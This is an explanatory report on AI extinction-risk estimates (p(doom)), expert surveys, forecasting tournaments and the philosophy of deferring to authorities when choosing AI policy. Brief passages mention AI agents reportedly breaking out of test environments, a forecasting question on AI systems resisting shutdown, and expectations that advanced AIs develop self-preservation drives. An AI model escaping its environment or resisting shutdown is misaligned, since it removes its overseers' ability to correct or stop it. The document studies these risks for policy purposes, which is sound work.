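# Choosing AI policy when an authority's estimate of the risk differs from one's own

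## What is the problem of choosing AI policy against an authority's estimate?

Governments, companies and voters have to decide how far to restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI), but the people who have studied its dangers longest disagree about how large those dangers are. Some expect advanced AI to kill everyone unless states forbid it, and others think the danger is close to zero. A decision-maker is anyone who must choose or support a policy, such as a voter, an official, a funder or the head of a company. Decision-makers often have some view of the risk already and then find that an authority, meaning a person or body with a claim to know more, holds a very different one. The problem is whether to back the policy that follows from the authority's premises or the one that follows from their own estimate.

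The blogger Scott Alexander described one form of this problem on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in AI safety. Alexander writes that most people in the field, including him, see a "5 or 15 or 30 percent" chance that AI turns catastrophically against humanity. They favour incremental measures: keeping AI companies honest and transparent, helping the more responsible ones stay in the race, studying how AI systems come to have goals, and deciding on more once the danger is easier to see. MIRI's staff are reluctant to give their own figure, which Alexander guesses is 95 to 99%, and they consider such measures far too weak. Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to ban further AI progress by treaty. Inspectors would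 monitor every large collection of AI training chips, the treaty would outlaw research into more efficient training, and the signatories would enforce the ban on other states, by bombing data centres as a last resort.

Alexander, whose own estimate is under 25%, thinks the book's assumptions call for this level of response. He does not share those assumptions, and he spends his own effort asking AI companies for somewhat more transparency. This leaves open how much weight he should give to the fact that people who have worked on the question since about 2005 do hold them.

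Sometimes the authority is less worried than the person choosing the policy. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he blames recent incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments on poor design and oversight. At a trade fair in Paris, he compared attempts to keep control of the technology to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie. A legislator who puts the risk at 10% and respects LeCun's knowledge must decide whether to restrict AI less than they would based on their own estimate alone.

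The rest of this report uses the following example. A decision-maker puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%. A pessimistic authority puts it at 95% and calls for a worldwide ban, while an optimistic authority puts it at 0.1% and calls for restraint in regulation. All three are estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster before 2100 if governments add no new restrictions. The figures are illustrative and are not measurements or any named person's position, but they resemble numbers in public circulation. For example, l-express.ca's *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* mentions 0.1%, 10% and even 100%.

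The decision-maker's estimate of 10% is much closer to the optimist's 0.1% than to the pessimist's 95% in percentage points, but it is far from both in odds, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. The decision-maker's odds are 1 to 9, the pessimist's 19 to 1 and the optimist's 1 to 999. To move from 10% to 95%, the decision-maker would need evidence 171 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. Moving from 10% to 0.1% would take evidence 111 times as likely in the safe world.

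How high a risk estimate seems also depends on the estimates of the people around you. In a talk, *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% admits to having lost sight of how terrible that is. The figure had come to seem low because the researcher's own estimate used to be much higher, as were those of the people they mostly argued with. Compared with a colleague's estimate of 0.1%, it would seem alarmingly high.

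### What p(doom) measures

People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is the probability, or credence, that a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term reached the general public in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) also cites a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly.

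Harford objects that a forecast needs a defined event and a deadline, and a p(doom) often has neither. The deadline can change the estimate considerably. He cites a panel of AI forecasters that puts the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People also easily lose track of deadlines. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later gives the date as 2030. Definitions of the event vary too. Shendruk takes "doom" to mean extinction, while others include an AI takeover that leaves people alive. One commenter on a forum post, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, has met people who quote 45% when they mean something like a 20% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of takeover. A listener may mistake the 45% for their estimate of extinction.

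For policy, the most important ambiguity concerns what the speaker assumes people will do. An unconditional p(doom) is an average over everything that governments and companies might do, weighted by how likely the speaker thinks each course is. A conditional figure is the probability of catastrophe given one particular course. If there were only two courses, a strong policy S and a weak one W, the relation would be

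P(doom) = P(S) × P(doom given S) + P(W) × P(doom given W).

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) gives conditional estimates of this kind, putting the risk of AI takeover at 7% under the plan with the most political and institutional support and at 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Suppose two people accept both numbers and, for simplicity, ignore the plans in between. If one thinks the well-supported plan has a 90% chance of coming about and the other thinks it has a 10% chance, their overall estimates are about 14% and 68%. They disagree only about politics, but anyone comparing their p(doom)s would think they disagreed about AI.

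A decision-maker who uses an unconditional figure to choose a policy can also reason in a circle. If the figure is low because the speaker expects sensible rules, it is no argument against those rules. LeCun's confidence seems to depend partly on such an expectation. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he opposed slowing AI down and called AI takeover science fiction, but also said that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft if the right safety standards are in place. A commenter on another forum post, *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, read his view as a bet that the problem will prove manageable in a variety of ways, with time to reconsider if things look bleak, though LeCun might reject that reading. Anyone who cites his optimism to oppose safety standards should check whether the optimism depends on them.

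Pessimists usually state the condition behind their estimates. The book's title begins with "if", and Aaron Scher of MIRI, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), expects disaster if humanity builds superintelligent AI "with our current methods and our current understanding". One objection to such estimates is that developers will use whatever methods exist by then, not today's, so the conditional figure may be far higher than the risk on the actual path. The running example therefore assumes no new restrictions but allows technical progress to continue.

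Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) altogether, although l-express.ca credits him with popularising it. In the thread reproduced in the forum post, he complains that people quote the number without saying which actions it assumes, that few of them have the training to state it meaningfully, and that they use it socially like an astrological sign. His most serious objection here is that people with the same number "may have wildly different models". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

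A formula from Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, makes the objection concrete. He breaks the risk down into four claims, A to D, and estimates it as

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

Catastrophe requires A to be true, at least one of B and C to be true, and D, which would avert the outcome, to be false. Someone who assigns these three conditions probabilities of 0.2, 1 and 0.5 arrives at 10%, as does someone who assigns them 1, 0.2 and 0.5. The first person doubts A and the second is certain of it, so they will want different research and react differently to the same news. Bengio offers the formula for a status quo in which people fail to take the risks seriously in time, and adds that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall probability by almost as much, which nobody could work out from the 10% alone.

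Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by long-standing sceptics of environmental catastrophe claims, makes much the same demand from the other end of the debate. It accepts that AI brings real risks but asks for the pathways and assumptions behind any number. Some commenters under the Yudkowsky post defend numbers. One thinks it would be crazy to discuss AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, but agrees that the most useful estimates are conditional on the safety measures in place. Both points seem right. A decision-maker needs some estimate of the level of risk, because no policy can remove more risk than there is, but that estimate alone does very little to settle which policy to choose.

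### Four inputs to a policy choice

Besides the credence in catastrophe, a policy choice depends on the effect of the policy, meaning how far it would lower that credence if it worked as intended. It depends on the value that the decision-maker places on the possible outcomes, including what the policy itself would cost. And it depends on feasibility, which is how likely the policy is to be adopted, enforced and effective if people try for it. Write p₀ for the probability of catastrophe without the policy, p₁ for the probability with the policy working, and f for feasibility. In the simplest case, where a failed attempt changes nothing, trying for the policy lowers the risk by

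f × (p₀ − p₁).

The decision-maker then has to value that reduction and set it against the costs.

Suppose two legislators both put p₀ at 10%. One thinks a worldwide ban would lower the risk to 2% and has a one in four chance of happening, so working for it is worth an expected reduction of 2 percentage points. The other thinks a ban would only drive development into secret programmes run by less careful people and leave the risk at 10%, so the ban is worth nothing, however feasible it is. An authority who persuaded the second legislator to raise p₀ from 10% to 95% would still not have made the case for a ban, unless the argument also changed the legislator's mind about secret programmes.

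The effect of an action on the risk can matter even to someone with no settled view of how large the risk is. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation uses only the change in the risk, but the size of the risk limits how far it can fall. If the risk is 0.1%, as the optimistic authority estimates, mathematicians would have to eliminate it entirely to save that many lives in expectation.

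Alexander is far from MIRI's 95% estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and he also disagrees with MIRI about feasibility. He writes that he never doubted the major powers could run a decent arms-control regime for AI chips once they had all agreed to one, since they have done such things before. But he thinks the book doesn't explain how to get them to agree. He is therefore fairly close to MIRI on whether a ban could be enforced, but he sees a gap in its plan that would remain even if he accepted the 95% estimate.

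Values are harder to isolate, because people seldom state them separately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is one of the industry leaders whom LeCun accuses of frightening the public with talk of AI killing everyone. Yet Altman also holds that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, notes that he and Anthropic still differ on regulation. That difference may come from the weight he gives to the benefits or from different expectations about what regulation would achieve, and his remark is consistent with either explanation. LeCun's position also depends partly on values. In the programme from TVW, he calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will come to filter what everyone reads and hears. A person who shares that fear will see concentrated control as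 a harm of any ban that puts AI in a few hands, and could oppose the ban whether their p(doom) is 0.1% or 10%.

### Deferring about facts and deferring about action

Deference means letting an authority's belief or advice replace or shift one's own. To say how much someone has deferred, we need to distinguish two credences. A person's own estimate is the credence they reach from the arguments and evidence, before considering what others believe. Their all-things-considered estimate takes those beliefs into account too. In the running example, the decision-maker's own estimate is 10%. The pessimist's 95% and the optimist's 0.1% are further evidence, so the all-things-considered estimate might be higher than 10%, lower or the same.

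Someone who defers to the authority about facts changes only their estimate of the risk. They move some way from 10% towards 95%, say, and then decide what to do using their own values and their own view of what governments can manage. Someone who defers about action supports the ban because the authority recommends it, perhaps while still putting the risk at 10%.

Gowers's case shows that someone can act on a risk without being as worried about it as the person asking for help. Until recently he worried more about climate change than about AI, though he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate. When Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and given up mathematical research to work on AI safety, asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute, he agreed. Gowers says he did not feel as concerned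 as Tsimerman, but he did not know how worried he ought to be, and with stakes that high he wanted more people thinking about the problem. This is at most a mild case of deference about action, and an easy one, because joining a panel has few downsides and makes sense whether the risk is 10% or 95%. A worldwide ban would have much larger downsides, so whether it makes sense may depend on which figure is right.

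Deferring to an authority about what to do also means accepting judgments outside the authority's expertise. A recommendation to ban AI depends on the authority's view of all four inputs, and nobody is an expert on all of them. Someone who has studied machine learning for thirty years may well know more than a legislator about how AI systems fail, but has no special expertise on whether Washington and Beijing would keep a treaty, or on how many years of medical progress are worth giving up for a given gain in safety. The writers in Breakthrough Journal disclaim any expert knowledge of AI and rely instead on their experience of how technologies develop and spread. A decision-maker could reasonably learn from both. Deferring only about facts is also risky, because a person who adopts the pessimist's 95% but thinks a treaty hopeless may arrive at a policy that no authority recommends.

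Alexander points out that AI is one of many subjects on which worried people say their claim would change everything if true. His other examples include falling sperm counts, collapsing birth rates and dying insects. A non-specialist can seldom be more than 90% sure that any one of these warnings is wrong, and even a 5 or 10% risk might seem to justify drastic measures. People mostly wait for firmer evidence. Alexander thinks this habit has spared the world dozens of upheavals over disasters that never came. He cites the fear of overpopulation as a case where people did act, which led to the forced sterilisation of millions. But waiting also left the United States unprepared for COVID-19, even though the virus was already clearly spreading. He would act earlier on AI than on the other warnings, because people would have little chance to react once a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre them.

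## How far apart are expert estimates of AI risk, and why?

Published estimates of AI risk range even more widely than the 0.1% and 95% in the running example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the p(doom)s of well-known people, which range from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. Hinton, Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are all between 10% and 25%. But such lists over-represent people with striking opinions. In surveys of larger groups, the typical expert's estimate is far from both extremes. Some of these surveys also asked why experts disagree.

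### Surveys published in 2025 and 2026

The newest estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. Two experts could therefore give 2% and 10% while disagreeing only about how fast AI will improve.

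These figures also depend on what the experts expect governments to do. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before AI could kill so many people. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A decision-maker therefore can't simply use the panel's figures as p₀, the risk without a new policy.

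Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher figures over a much shorter period, because they asked about smaller disasters. Late in 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 participants considered 24 kinds of risk and, assuming that governments and organisations add no new safeguards, gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible damage, such as damage to democracy. A million deaths is roughly one eight-hundredth of the toll in the institute's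 question.

Saeri and colleagues also asked about a world with pragmatic safeguards, where only five risks stayed above 10%. This helps decision-makers because it compares the risk with and without a policy, which most surveys do not. But the 10% line has no special meaning, and the researchers warn that small changes to their severity scale could move a risk across it.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, reports the largest of these surveys to ask about extinction itself. The 2,778 respondents, who had all published in leading AI venues, answered in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so many of them put the risk at least as high as the decision-maker at 10% does. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a survey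 from December 2024 in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%. A quarter put it at 1% or less, and another quarter at 25% or more.

Researchers may still agree more about policy than these numbers suggest. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If these researchers resemble those in the earlier surveys, many of them want a slowdown without having a very high p(doom).

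Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind these estimates by asking 111 academics, engineers and AI safety researchers how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster tended to expect that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, that humans could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the other expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Yet 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% called those risks overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both opinions.

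*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and March 2026. It used language models to break each argument into its premises and sort these into present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the premises on which they clashed. A clash counted as a root if it would remain after the speakers settled the others. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the roots, forecasts 26%, present facts 19% and values 11%, leaving about 4% for definitions.

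Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the arguments people make in public may not be the ones that convinced them. But two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. The result is also consistent with an earlier experiment that brought the two sides together.

### The 2022 tournament and the adversarial collaboration

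From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various global disasters. They first made forecasts individually, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons, with prizes for the best. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the institute scored participants partly on how well they predicted one another's answers. According to Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, their median estimates were about 2% and 12%.

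The Forecasting Research Institute investigated this difference through an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and met by video. They estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

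The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4 had made them more hopeful about politics.

The institute used the project to test four explanations for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against one of them, that the two sides had not engaged seriously or had misunderstood each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

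Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. Participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates as much as possible. Suppose someone at 25% identifies an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, comes back to 25%:

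0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was about this informative or more so. But the answer to a question can change both groups' estimates without bringing them closer together. The question that narrowed the gap most was whether evaluators would find before 2030 that AI systems could operate autonomously and resist being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would reduce the difference between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

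The groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and added other severe harms, such as the loss of half the population or a lasting fall in well-being, the median sceptic said 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. The new question changed both the period and the outcomes, so it is hard to tell how much each change narrowed the gap. Still, many of the sceptics evidently saw a serious risk from AI, but thought that the damage would take longer or fall short of extinction.

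The institute also found signs of the last explanation, that the groups had different worldviews. Sceptics tended to start from the slow pace at which the world usually changes, while concerned participants started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

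### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Experts and superforecasters now disagree less about AI's capabilities. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. By the spring of 2026, the two groups on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had almost identical expectations. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI roughly as an AI that does nearly all desk work better than most professionals at an affordable cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected this agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

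People who expected fast AI progress have so far been more accurate than those who expected slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's 2022 forecasts with AI's later results on three benchmarks and at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level. On average, experts had given these outcomes a 25% chance and superforecasters 10%. A decision-maker whose low estimate of the risk depends on slow progress should therefore take pessimists more seriously than in 2022.

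However, people who agree about capabilities can still disagree about catastrophe. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, although the wording of the two questions differed slightly. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with known answers and their estimates of existential risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that one group predicted most AI research benchmarks well, and that three-quarters of its members gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to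 extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy on benchmarks supports their views on capabilities much more than their views on catastrophe.

Most of the remaining disagreement concerns how AI would fail and whether people could recover. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's arguments with Yampolskiy's and found that both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and many well-behaved AIs to counteract a bad one. He also argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that nobody gets a second chance after extinction, and that permanent safety would require an enormously complex program to run without a bug for a century or more.

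Researchers can test parts of this dispute, such as how often AI systems acquire goals their developers never intended and whether safety methods still work as the systems improve. But an experiment can't safely show whether humanity would survive losing control of a superintelligence. Experts also disagree about which past cases are relevant. LeCun's confidence makes sense if the right comparison is the history of new technologies, while the history of less intelligent species supports the pessimists. Most of the evidence that arrives before 2030 probably won't settle which comparison is right, which would explain why resolving the best crux was expected to close only 5% of the gap.

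A decision-maker can settle differences in definition without new evidence, by asking what the authority means. This removes some apparent disagreements and makes the rest easier to locate. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Both figures are for extinction. One reader of the institute's summary, whose estimates otherwise resembled the concerned group's, thought extinction about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

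No amount of evidence would resolve differences in values, but those differences explain little of the disagreement about the size of the risk. Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration found their own low estimates worrying, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Hadshar reports that when the tournament asked superforecasters and experts how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. Values may matter more when people choose a policy and have to say what they would give up for safety. They are also easy to miss, since the speakers in the podcasts left 42.5% of their value premises unstated and the language models had to infer them. A decision-maker who disagrees with an authority about how much medical progress to sacrifice for safety has no reason to wait for research to settle the disagreement.

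Some researchers suspect that sceptics don't know the safety literature. In Field's survey, 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AIs more capable than humans), 15% thought that we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does.

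The evidence that unfamiliarity with the arguments for danger makes experts less worried about AI is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in the answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Field gave participants randomly chosen passages, some of them warnings about AI, and found no clear change in their opinions. A short passage is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their views after a median of 80 hours. It still makes sense to ask an optimistic authority to explain the main arguments for danger. If the authority can explain them and remains unconvinced, more reading will probably not resolve the disagreement.

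### Who answers, and how the wording changes the result

People who take part in a survey about AI risk may care about it more than those who don't. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied. Roughly ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. The average estimate can also depend heavily on which group is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event, whose average estimate was 50.5%, with the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, whose average was 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered a slightly different question more than two years later. The researchers' median was only 5%, well below their average, because a minority gave very high estimates.

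Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the researchers' survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them were asked from the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom. If many others stayed away for this reason, the survey would overstate the average researcher's concern. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, gives reasons in its *FAQ* to doubt that the effect is large. The invitation did not mention risk, 15% of the people contacted took part, and about 95% of those who started finished. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

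The same group found that answers depend on how the question is worded. It asked some researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI, and the median was 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely. AI Impacts also cites an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of very rare events and answering in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers would change their answers that much, but the result is a reason not to read much into the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%.

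Respondents don't give their own probability on some questions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panellists whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out a similar problem in an earlier result, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives the answers of 241 models to the AI Impacts question, but these answers can't settle the matter neutrally because the models learned from texts in which people argue about the same risk. Some experts decline to give a number, and a median leaves them out. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%. Others thought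 the risk was low, and a third group said that too little is known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

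## How much should an authority's estimate change one's own?

Philosophers usually approach this question through small cases in which two people reach different answers from the same evidence. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Neither is more tired than usual or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen concludes that each friend should give the two answers roughly equal credence.

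The equal weight view holds that people should give an epistemic peer's opinion the same weight as their own. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defines a peer as someone you would expect, before working on a question, to be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed. Elga defends the view by imagining two such peers who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed, then after many disagreements that person could conclude that the other had made most of the mistakes and was the worse judge. Elga finds this absurd, because comparing two sets of guesses can't show which set is better.

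An authority is arguably a better judge than a peer, so the same reasoning requires a larger change in one's estimate. Christensen imagines two doctors who study the same patient. The first gives diagnosis A a 65% chance and diagnosis B 35%, while the second gives the reverse. If the first doctor knows from long experience that the second is slightly more reliable, Christensen thinks the first should treat the patient for B. Similarly, a decision-maker at 10% who thinks the pessimist, at 95%, is a slightly better judge of AI risk should end up closer to 95% than to 10%.

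Some decision-makers will want to avoid this result by dismissing the pessimist's figure as absurd, which Christensen allows in extreme cases. If the friend in the restaurant says that everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other diner can ignore the answer because a share can't exceed the total. That check is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and nobody has an equally reliable check on estimates of AI risk. Elga adds that the exception can disappear if each person finds the other's answer insane and past disputes of this kind have gone either way. The pessimist at 95% and the optimist at 0.1% presumably find each other's figures absurd too.

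Elga gives a better reason for moving less towards an authority's estimate. His example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is intelligent and well informed but wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. If Ann tries to set aside her views on all these questions, she has too little left to judge Beth by, and the equal weight view gives no definite answer. Disagreements about AI risk are partly like this. The Forecasting Research Institute found that sceptics and concerned experts start from different views of how the world changes, which affect their answers to many related questions.

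Decision-makers could abuse this argument, since it lets them discount anyone who disagrees with them about enough things. Christensen is stricter and thinks people need a reason independent of the disputed reasoning before they can blame the other person for the mistake. Elga also says his view requires much more deference than most people show. A decision-maker who shares most of the pessimist's assumptions, and differs only on whether safety methods will improve in time, can't use Ann's excuse.

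### What the evidence itself supports

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person has read the evidence. In one of his cases, two peers give a hypothesis 80% and 20% on the same evidence, and 20% is the right response. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, so the person who read the evidence correctly has to move as far as the person who misread it. In another case, two peers are at 70% and 90% when their evidence supports only 30%. They split the difference and settle on 80%. Kelly thinks this is far too easy a way to acquire a reasonable belief, because neither peer had a good reason for a high estimate.

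Kelly thinks that even a person who is right should take other people's opinions into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it separately to several colleagues, all of whom reject it. The mathematician should become less confident, because the colleagues' verdicts are evidence of an error, even though that evidence is misleading. On Kelly's total evidence view, a reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and what other people have concluded from it. How much each counts varies from case to case. A proof can justify confidence despite one colleague's doubts, but the opinions of a very large number of independent peers can outweigh almost any argument.

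Kelly's view is hard to use because people can't directly tell whether they are the one who read the evidence correctly. Christensen illustrates this with a doctor who learns that she has taken a drug that causes errors in 99% of the people who take it. Even if she is among the unaffected 1%, she has to ask someone to check the dose she has just calculated. A decision-maker who estimates the risk at 10% is in a similar but less extreme position.

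The two views therefore give more similar advice about AI risk than about the abstract cases. None of the arguments about AI catastrophe is close to a proof, and most legislators have seen only a small part of them. When the original evidence is this weak, Kelly's view also requires a considerable change in one's estimate. Its practical advantage is that the arguments still count after two people have compared estimates, so a decision-maker who has found a specific gap in the pessimist's main argument can still give that gap weight.

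A decision-maker could also resist changing their estimate by arguing that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one credence. Kelly believes this, although he doesn't rely on it in his main argument. It could excuse a decision-maker for staying at 10% when an authority's estimate is 12%. It helps much less when the authority's estimate is 95% because, as Christensen notes, two opinions can be so far apart that at least one is probably a mistake.

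The equal weight view also applies to disagreements about itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the view, so its supporters should become less confident in it when their peers reject it. This is a reason not to treat "move halfway" as a law of rational belief.

### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a much stronger kind of deference, known as the preemption thesis. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) summarises it as the view that people who learn what an authority believes should adopt that belief and let it replace all their previous reasons on the matter. In the running example, the decision-maker would go straight to 95% and stop weighing the reasons that led to 10%.

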